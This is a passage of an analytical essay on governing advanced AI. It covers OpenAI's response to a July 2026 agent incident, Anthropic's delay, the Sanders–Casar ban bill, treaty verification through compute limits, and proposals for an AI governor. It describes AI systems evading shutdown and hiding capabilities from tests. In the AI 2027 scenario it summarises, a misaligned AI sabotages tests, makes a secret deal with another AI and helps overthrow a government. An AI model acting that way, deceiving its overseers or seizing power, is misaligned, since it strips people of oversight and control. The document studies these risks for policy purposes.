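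There is still a good case for self-policing. OpenAI's staff could read the agents' reasoning and stop the runs, which no outside inspector could have done without their help. The company also changed its rules much faster than a legislature could. The EU's postponement law was fast for legislation and still took eight months. By 26 August, 37 days after recognising its agents' role, OpenAI had required monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. It had also paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold, at what it described as significant cost.

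Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord tries to balance regulation with room for innovation, including new ways to make models safer. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also considers the accord a positive step in many ways, though it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

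Critics doubt that companies will keep restraining themselves when it is expensive. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued for legal liability and regulation, because competition pushes developers into unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. In July some of those consequences fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in any test and had to rebuild part of its infrastructure. A company that can tighten its rules in five weeks can loosen them as quickly, and nobody could penalise it under the accord.

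Outsiders also depend on the company for information. The METR and Redwood team spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The paper gives the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, but Forlini reported that OpenAI had asked the team to look only at 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes the signs that OpenAI missed in May. OpenAI was unusually open in letting the team see the agents' raw reasoning, but it was not required to do so. A regulator with the power to demand documents could have chosen its own dates, but only if its law covered internal tests.

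### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic has since gone further than the accord requires. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. This restricts internal use, which is how OpenAI's experimental model was being used when it caused the damage.

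The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of its length. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime and the delay does not bind its competitors. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could easily be wrong, but even if it were five times higher, the postponement would be 15 days at most.

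Two or three days would make no difference to a legislature that needs months or years to pass a law. The delay matters more inside Anthropic, where staff have six more weeks to work on security before the training starts. OpenAI took about five weeks in the summer to investigate its incident and announce new rules, so six weeks can be enough for a company to make useful changes.

A pause by all the leading developers would probably postpone dangerous capabilities for much longer. Each would have a reason to cheat, though, since it could gain an advantage by continuing to train while the others paused. The accord does not commit its signatories to pausing, and most of the world's AI developers have not signed it.

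## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and treaties to prevent superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, six days before company leaders signed the White House accord. The bill would make a pause compulsory and permanently forbid anyone in the United States to build a superintelligence.

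A ban avoids much of the difficulty of keeping up with a superintelligence, because it applies before anyone has built one. Officials have to find chips, inspect data centres and prosecute companies, all of which happen slowly enough for people to handle. A ban could work without a machine regulator even if steps 1 and 2 of the case for one are both true. But somebody has to define what is forbidden, and the ban has to reach every country that could build a superintelligence.

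### What the bill would ban

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on 3 September, applied the term to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text of 23 September covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

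A system that only matches people across a broad range of tasks is closer to what the industry calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI. On the day Sanders announced his plan, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The first definition might therefore have banned a product already on sale.

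The second definition is stricter, but it still requires far less than the definition from Genewein and colleagues, under which a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of experts. A system slightly better than people at 51% of tasks would seem to meet the second definition. Before sending anyone to prison, a judge would also need to know which tasks count and whether "human" means an average person or a specialist.

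Since a developer might build a superintelligence by accident, the bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to hack, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list also includes the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics. The ban would also apply to internal use, so it would cover unreleased models like the one behind most of the July attack.

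Del Schlangen, who wrote the critique in Reason, objects that the list describes AI that companies already use. The objection is strong, because the sponsors themselves said in a September press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs, but by the sponsors' own description the bill would permanently ban the leading models, not just pause them. The sponsors may well want that, but if so, "superintelligence" is a misleading name for what they would ban.

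Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness is a common standard in criminal law, and it seems reasonable for a developer who sees warning signs and carries on. However, it usually means ignoring a known risk, and developers can't easily know which characteristics "could lead to" superintelligence.

People can also design around a list of traits. The 1994 US assault weapons ban defined many of the banned rifles by features such as folding stocks and bayonet mounts, and manufacturers soon sold very similar rifles without them. AI is even harder to regulate this way because a model that can deceive people might hide that ability when tested for it.

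### The pause and the new department

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI. Stan reports that the sponsors define this as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release.

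The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, with advice from a board of experts. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

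Under these rules the developers would have to wait for the government. If the new department took as long to open as the EU took to pass the AI Act, the largest American training runs would stop for 39 months. The companies would therefore have a strong incentive to help the department hire, while people who wanted the pause to last would have an incentive to obstruct it. A Senate that refused to confirm the department's head might prolong the pause for years.

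The power to supervise the destruction of a superintelligence is much less reassuring, because the department would need it only if the ban had already failed. By then, the system might be able to resist. Even if it didn't, officials could miss a running copy, as OpenAI did in July when it shut down the other copies of its experimental model.

### Support, criticism and prospects

The sponsors argue that they are holding companies to their word in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. OpenAI and Meta had said they would halt development of systems they could not make safe, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The release cites the July incident as a reason to act.

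Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to AP's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

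AP considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree even on much weaker rules. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Casar seems to be planning for that. In an interview released on 11 November, he called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. He thought it might attract some Republicans.

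A narrower bill would be easier to pass but would still need to define "recursive self-improvement", a term that the current bill uses once and never defines, according to Reason. A coding assistant that saves a researcher an hour contributes a little to the next model. Banning every such contribution would stop most AI research, but a ban limited to research without any human involvement would be easy to avoid by having an employee approve each step.

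In March, Sanders had already introduced a much simpler bill to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Inspectors can easily see whether someone is building a data centre, but the bill would still have let companies train larger models in existing ones.

### How inspectors would check a treaty

The Sanders and Casar bill would bind people in the United States. It would also direct the government to seek agreements that ban superintelligence worldwide, supported by export controls and coordination with allies. Casar says some people in the tech industry oppose a mandatory US pause without such an agreement.

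Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until people know how to avoid its dangers, potentially for decades. The researchers start from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, but they also ask how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty, MIRI's Aaron Scher explains that the agreement has to be global because a superintelligence built in any country would endanger the rest.

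Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, would have to keep their chips in a declared facility where inspectors could monitor them.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. An H100 performs roughly 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so 16 of them perform 8 × 10^15. To reach 10^24 operations, they would need

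10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds,

or about four years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small owners and concentrate on large clusters.

Large clusters are hard to hide. A 100-day training run of 10^26 operations would need about 23,000 H100s. If each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw 32 megawatts, about as much as 27,000 American homes. Satellites, electricity records or informants could reveal a site of that size.

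Inspectors could also track chips from the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. If the factories ship 100,000 chips and inspectors find 90,000 in declared facilities, someone has to account for the other 10,000, even if nobody knows where they are. Chips sold before the treaty would be harder to trace, especially smuggled ones.

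Once inspectors found the chips, they would still have to distinguish training, which the treaty limits, from running finished models for customers, which it mostly allows. In conventional training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, so inspectors could hinder it by limiting the connections between groups of chips. This would work less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks, because much of it consists of running the model. Inspectors could check the code and records directly, but a government or company might refuse to let a rival's inspectors examine its most valuable software.

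None of these checks requires an inspector as intelligent as the systems the treaty is meant to prevent. But the governments and companies under inspection would have help from AI systems just below the treaty's limit, which might be very good at disguising purchases or falsifying records.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

OpenAI suggested in 2023 that companies could start by voluntarily doing what an international agency might later require, and that countries could then turn those practices into law. Under its proposal, projects below a significant capability threshold would need no licence or audit. The agency would focus on risks to human survival and let countries decide questions such as what an AI may say.

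It is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps accounts of nuclear material and sends inspectors to check them. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that a state could make a bomb. Like plutonium, AI chips are scarce physical objects that inspectors can count. But a finished AI model is a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspectors who arrived after training had finished might therefore miss the model even if they found the chips.

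The agency's record is mixed. Until the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. The agency later obtained wider access in many countries. North Korea expelled its inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. An AI treaty with a similar record might slow AI down, but that would not be enough if a single superintelligence could cause human extinction, as the MIRI researchers fear.

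OpenAI thought that trying to stop superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". It argued that the benefits were enormous, the cost of building it fell every year, and more and more groups were trying. Stopping them all would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion, since it wanted to build superintelligence. But it was right about falling costs, which are the main reason it is hard to decide where a ban should start.

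### The UN General Assembly in September 2026

Governments discussed international controls in New York the same week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that on Monday 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control.

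In *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, Borenstein (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Guterres also wanted a multilateral framework for managing the risks, and said that the leading AI countries must share information about new dangers. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, asked for regulation of AI and large technology companies. Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls.

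President Trump said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he also said his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. He said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change.

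The heads of American AI companies disagreed with him. Roytburg (2026) reported the clash in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, days before Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping. On Wednesday, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, all of which fall well short of a ban. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, also wanted less than a ban, proposing an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

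Trump and the MIRI researchers disagree about what the winner of the race would get. If the winner controls the superintelligence, each country gains by building it, whatever its rival does. A treaty would then need severe penalties and strict inspections to deter cheating, because the prize is so large. If the winner loses control and everyone dies, each country is better off not building it, even if its rival is tempted to. A treaty would then mainly need to convince each country that the other also understands the danger.

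Governments don't know whether a superintelligence could be controlled, and they may not agree on the odds. A country that thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping control might take a risk that its rival considers insane. If control is possible, a US-only ban would let China be the first to have a superintelligence it can control. If control isn't possible, the ban would only delay a catastrophe unless the United States used the time to get an agreement.

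Countries can also act without a treaty. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, wants every country to license AI companies and keep those that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. He also wants a halt to recursive self-improvement. A company shut out of foreign markets would lose revenue even if its own government refused to regulate it, but it could still train a model in its own country.

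### Thresholds of training compute

A ban on superintelligence, whether by law or by treaty, has to apply before anyone knows what a new model can do. The usual solution is to regulate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, inspectors can check it against the chips and time available, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

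The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and also counts later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under both laws, developers of models above the threshold have duties such as reporting serious incidents and describing how they manage risks, but neither law bans those models.

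Mistakes under these laws therefore do fairly little harm. If California's threshold misses a dangerous model, the state doesn't receive some reports and documents, whereas a similar gap in a treaty could allow someone to build the superintelligence it was meant to prevent.

California's threshold of 10^26 operations already misses many models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator who relied on outside estimates could wrongly count a model as above the threshold. The EU's threshold, which the Sanders and Casar bill also uses for its pause, is ten times lower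 and may well cover many of the models that California's misses.

The main reason is that developers have learned to get more from each operation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a sixth each year, so after two years a fixed cap permits what once took 36 times as much compute. Over the 39 months the EU took to pass the AI Act, the factor would be about 340.

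Inspectors would also have more trouble finding the chips. Suppose a dangerous level of capability takes 10^26 operations today, and a developer wants to reach it in 100 days with H100s:

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 23,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3,900 | 5.4 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 640 | 0.9 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 110 | 0.15 megawatts |

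After three years, the cluster needed for a training run that once took a large data centre would fit in a few rooms. Newer chips would make it even smaller.

The sixfold figure estimates past progress, and the future rate could be quite different. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the factor after two years would be 9. Some improvements may also work only in very large training runs, which would make small secret clusters less dangerous than the table suggests.

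A cap on training compute also doesn't restrict how a developer uses a model after training. The developer can have the finished model use more compute on each problem or run thousands of copies together, as in the July incident. If Bostrom's collective superintelligence is possible, a developer might assemble one from models that are each below the threshold. A limit on the total number of chips would restrict these uses.

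### Falling caps and limits on research

One reply is to lower the cap as efficiency improves. A law could set the schedule in advance, so that legislators would not have to vote on each reduction. If the schedule assumed that efficiency improves sixfold a year, a cap of 10^25 would fall to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. If efficiency actually improved tenfold a year, the cap after two years would permit the equivalent of 2.8 times as much compute as intended (100 ÷ 36). If it improved threefold a year, the cap would be four times tighter than necessary.

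An agency could correct such errors by measuring progress and adjusting the cap. The European Commission can change its threshold, and California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year. According to Congress Docket, S. 2938, another US Senate bill, would let the energy secretary replace a threshold of 10^26 with a different definition, but only with the approval of Congress. Requiring this approval would give elected politicians more control and make the update slower.

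Lower caps also restrict more people. Sixteen H100s could perform 2.8 × 10^23 operations in about 13 months, so after two years a falling cap would start to affect owners whom the MIRI draft treats as too small to monitor. A few years later the cap might also restrict university laboratories and ordinary businesses, and the treaty would begin to resemble the surveillance regime that OpenAI warned about.

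The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. If researchers stopped finding more efficient methods, the cap could stay where it was. But research is much harder to police than a data centre, because ideas need no electricity and researchers can take them to another country. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

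Limits on chips would also slow research, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The sixfold rate comes from a period when companies spent heavily on experiments. Progress would probably be much slower under a treaty that took away most of their chips, so the table may overstate how quickly a cap would fail. Nobody knows how much slower it would be, particularly if AI agents could find improvements with few chips.

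Such a treaty could give people years to work on making superintelligence safe, which is the purpose of the MIRI draft. It would be much less reliable as the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar want, because inspectors would have to monitor more and smaller clusters every year unless efficiency gains nearly stopped. Some writers would give an AI both that work and the power to enforce the treaty.

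## Proposals for a single AI with authority over other AI

An AI governor would be a single AI system with binding authority over other AI systems. It could look for secret training runs everywhere at once and stop one within seconds of finding it. Few people have described such a system in detail, and most of those who have are uneasy about it.

### The AI Nanny

The best-known proposal is the "AI Nanny", which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel put forward in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) and discussed again in a journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Singularity is the point at which machines far smarter than people begin to transform the world unpredictably. Goertzel wanted to postpone it until people had worked out how to make it go well.

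The Nanny would be "somewhat above the human level", which for Goertzel might mean as far above us as we are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide, both online and physical. It would control a huge number of robots and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation in people's homes. Its actions would be whatever it calculated would best serve a fixed set of goals:

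- never change these goals, except under very strong pressure
- avoid increasing its own intelligence quickly
- hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods
- prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
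- stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it is misinterpreting its goals

Goertzel chose the name because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He admitted that 200 years was an arbitrary figure. If people still didn't know how to build a safe superintelligence by then, they could restart the Nanny for another couple of centuries. The 2012 paper also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

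Unlike a human nanny, the Nanny would end its job by handing control to a stronger AI rather than to the people it had looked after. Those people would presumably have helped design the successor, but the list gives them no vote on it and includes no off switch. The Nanny itself would judge what a majority would oppose and whose suggestions were thoughtful.

Goertzel preferred an AI Nanny to human regulation because he thought government agencies were too slow and unsophisticated to keep up with technology. His argument has five premises. Nobody can realistically halt technological progress, since China and Russia would treat an American halt as an opportunity. Small groups can do more and more damage with fewer resources. People are becoming less able to monitor dangerous technology. A Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.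 A permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable.

The second premise fits AI well, because the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling. The third is less certain, since inspectors could find large training clusters today. Most of the argument depends on the fourth premise, which is the weakest. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of making any superintelligence safe, according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*.

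Goertzel thought that giving an AI the Nanny's goals would be fairly easy if its designers had built it around an explicit list of goals, as he was trying to do. He accepted that it might be much harder if they understood poorly how the system worked. The leading AI models of 2026 are closer to the second case. Their developers train large neural networks on examples, and can write down the goals they want but cannot directly check whether training has produced them. At the fiftyfold speed assumed earlier, the Nanny would also have to keep its goals unchanged through 10,000 years' worth of thinking.

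Goertzel called his own proposal "odious", but he said the same of government, which he considered necessary because the alternative was rule by armed gangs.

### The singleton

While in charge, the Nanny would be what Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A world democracy, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

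A singleton could solve problems that arise because no one has authority over the competing parties. In an arms race, for example, each country may prefer that everyone stops but refuse to stop alone. A singleton could make them all stop. Bostrom also thought a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, because it could enforce a few background conditions and leave everything else to people. An AI governor of this kind might do nothing except prevent anyone from building a rival superintelligence. Goertzel's Nanny, which also has to abolish disease and scarcity, would have many more reasons to interfere.

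The coalition in the MIRI researchers' draft treaty would not be a singleton, because the United States or China could still leave. Each would have to worry that the other was preparing to leave, and a treaty-enforcing AI is supposed to remove that worry.

### A treaty that enforces itself

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, the United States and China create such an AI by negotiation. In both of the scenario's endings, each country has a superintelligence and a growing robot army, and neither trusts the other. Their AIs propose a joint successor, called Consensus-1, to replace both countries' existing systems.

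In the more hopeful ending, Consensus-1 prioritizes enforcing the treaty over any later order or attempt to retrain it. The countries also manufacture chips that can run only this AI, and gradually replace their old chips with them under international inspection. A country that breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already obeys the treaty, as well as everything its rival has. Inspectors don't have to find every hidden chip, because Consensus-1 can search for the rest once it runs on most chips.

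A joint AI is an ingenious answer to distrust between states, but it assumes that people already know how to build an AI they can trust. *AI 2027* acknowledges that designing one is impossible today and would become easy only once developers could reliably align a superintelligence. In the scenario's darker ending, they can't, and both countries' AIs are misaligned. The joint AI, Consensus-1, is a compromise between those two AIs' goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

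In the other ending, the American AI is aligned but the Chinese one isn't. The two AIs privately agree to divide the resources of space between them, then write a "decoy" treaty for the public. The same mechanism enforces the private deal and the treaty. American diplomats suspect that China's AI is misaligned and propose tests. The Chinese have older models run the tests, and the AI passes. The Americans reply that it may have sabotaged the tests, and nobody can settle the question. Around 2030, China's AI systems help to overthrow the government that signed the treaty.

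These events are fictional, so they are not evidence of what a real treaty AI would do, but they show a real conflict in the design. Neither government would have reason to rely on Consensus-1 if the other could retrain it, but if nobody can retrain it, any mistake in its goals becomes permanent. A better design might accept changes only when both governments ordered them together. This would keep the treaty credible and still allow corrections, but the AI would have to be corrigible to the two governments acting jointly, and each government would need advice that did not come from an AI with an interest in the outcome.

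Kokotajlo's team described the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation. The team published its recommendations in *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan calls for a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, spread power widely and keep everything reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that companies in several countries would scale up over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

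Even a trustworthy AI enforcer would need institutions to put it in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines an aligned, superhuman AI whose makers ask it to run a worldwide monitoring system. The AI quickly thinks of better monitoring methods than any human has, but building the system still takes time, trust and political support.

### Whether an AI would restrain itself

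An AI governor seems to need another governor above it, and so on without end. This regress might stop if a powerful AI had its own reasons not to seek more power. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) built a model in which the regress stops for this reason.

Gans starts from Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which takes over the world's resources to do so. His argument then goes as follows:

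1. In a "jungle economy", an idea from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, a stronger agent can take everything that a weaker one owns. If an AI is stronger than every human and always benefits from more resources, it ends up with all of them.
2. A new AI starts with no strength and must spend resources to gain it. At strength *y* it can take *R*(*y*), the total owned by everyone weaker than *y*, and the cost of reaching that strength is *c*(*y*). It therefore tries to make *R*(*y*) − *c*(*y*) as large as possible. If a little more strength always brings in more than it costs, the AI continues until it is the strongest agent and owns everything.
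3. Gans now assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. He also assumes that gaining strength requires an AI that specialises in gaining strength.
4. This gives the paperclip AI a control problem of its own. The power-seeking AI would have different interests and greater strength, and it would want more than its creator and everyone weaker own between them. It would take the paperclip AI's resources and spend them on gaining still more power.
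5. Switching it on would therefore mean no paperclips at all, so the paperclip AI doesn't do it. It can safely switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they have no power to take its resources. By the same reasoning, they won't switch on a power-seeking AI either.

The paperclip AI stays weak and has to get its metal through voluntary trade, so Gans concludes that its existence cannot make people worse off. If he is right, at least some superintelligent systems would need much less governing than people fear.

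The third step is the most doubtful. If an AI can become more capable while keeping its own goals, it doesn't need a separate power-seeking AI and faces no control problem. Gans acknowledges that he can't rule this out, and that the original catastrophe would then follow. An AI might also become more powerful by running more copies of itself, which would have the same goals as the original.

A superintelligence might also be better than people at controlling what it creates. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-5 works out how to build a successor aligned with Agent-5. Gans doubts that this would be easy. Suppose the paperclip AI tells a power-seeking AI to collect resources, hand them over and then switch itself off. The new AI might never be certain it had finished, and because it couldn't undo switching itself off, it might keep collecting just in case. This is a reasonable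 worry, but it doesn't show that the problem is as hard for a superintelligence as it is for us.

The model also assumes that the loss of control is certain. Suppose the paperclip AI has enough metal for 100 paperclips, and a power-seeking AI could obtain enough for 10,000. If the new AI hands the metal over with probability *p*, and otherwise the paperclip AI loses everything, then switching on the new AI yields 10,000 × *p* paperclips on average. That is more than 100 whenever *p* is above 1%, so an AI that cared only about the average number of paperclips would take a 98% risk of losing everything.

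Finally, Gans's model includes only one AI. If there were several, each might build something dangerous because it expected the others to. Human developers already behave a little like this. They face the control problem Gans describes, and many say so, but they keep building more capable systems, partly because their competitors do.

Gans's reasoning also suggests a problem for the AI Nanny, which is supposed to give control to a more intelligent AI after 200 years. If the successor had different goals, handing over control would put most of the Nanny's other goals at risk. The Nanny might therefore find reasons to interpret the handover instruction as narrowly as possible.

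### Rost's six tests

Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues that even an aligned AI governor that tried to do its job would fail most of the tests people apply to powerful institutions. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), he traces this to an assumption political theorists rarely state, that rulers and ruled think in roughly similar ways and at roughly similar levels.

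He doesn't test a world dictator like the Nanny. He specifies a much more limited "bounded superintelligent authority", which must meet five conditions:

1. It is substantially more capable than any human or human institution across many areas of government, and it has a defined role within a system that has several levels.
2. A constitution limits it to a particular domain, such as checking compliance with a treaty.
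3. National, regional and local governments keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
5. Its mandate expires unless they periodically renew it.

Rost sets six tests, and a proposal has to pass all of them. He tries each test on an existing human arrangement before applying it to a single AI with authority over other AI.

| Test | What it asks | Human example | Rost's verdict on the AI authority |
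|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a defensible right to rule? | A risk-scoring program in criminal sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | The dictators of the Roman Republic | Depends on technical progress |
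| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Structural failure that better design might mend |
| Resilience | Can the wider system survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might mend |

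Rost calls a failure "structural" if it comes from the gap in ability itself and would occur however engineers built the system. He is more hopeful about accountability and corrigibility, though he stresses that nobody has demonstrated a corrigible system at this level. He leaves open the possibility that a very capable AI might choose to accept correction because it had concluded it could not govern well without people's trust.

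The problem with legitimacy rests on the idea that a government owes its citizens reasons they can assess. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely offenders are to commit more crimes, but required warnings about its limits. The program's developer had kept the method secret. Rost calls this opacity, which disclosure or better tools could remedy. A superintelligence might also be incomprehensible, meaning that people could not follow its reasoning even if they could see all of it. Restricting it to reasoning that people could follow might remove the advantage for which it was appointed.

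The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. The usual remedy is to reform the institution, for example by replacing officials or narrowing their powers. But these reforms don't close a gap in ability between the governor and the people, and a legal right to override the governor is of little use if people can't tell when to use it or make it work.

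The third structural failure concerns subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level of government that can handle them. A superintelligence could handle nearly everything better than a city council, so there would always be a case for giving it more to do. Rost describes three ways its role might grow. Legislatures could vote to hand over one task after another, each time for good reasons. In a pandemic or a financial crash, the AI might exceed its powers, get good results, and receive approval afterwards. And since most problems overlap, it could often argue that it needed control of a related area to do its own job properly.

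Rost suggests a constitution that is hard to change, rules for emergencies agreed in advance, and an independent body to decide the limits of the AI's authority. The first two seem workable. The independent body would help only if its members could judge the AI's claim that it needed more power, and they might find that as difficult as everyone else would.

A single governing AI would also be a single point of failure. Several AIs that checked one another might reduce this danger.

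### Why the checks fail together

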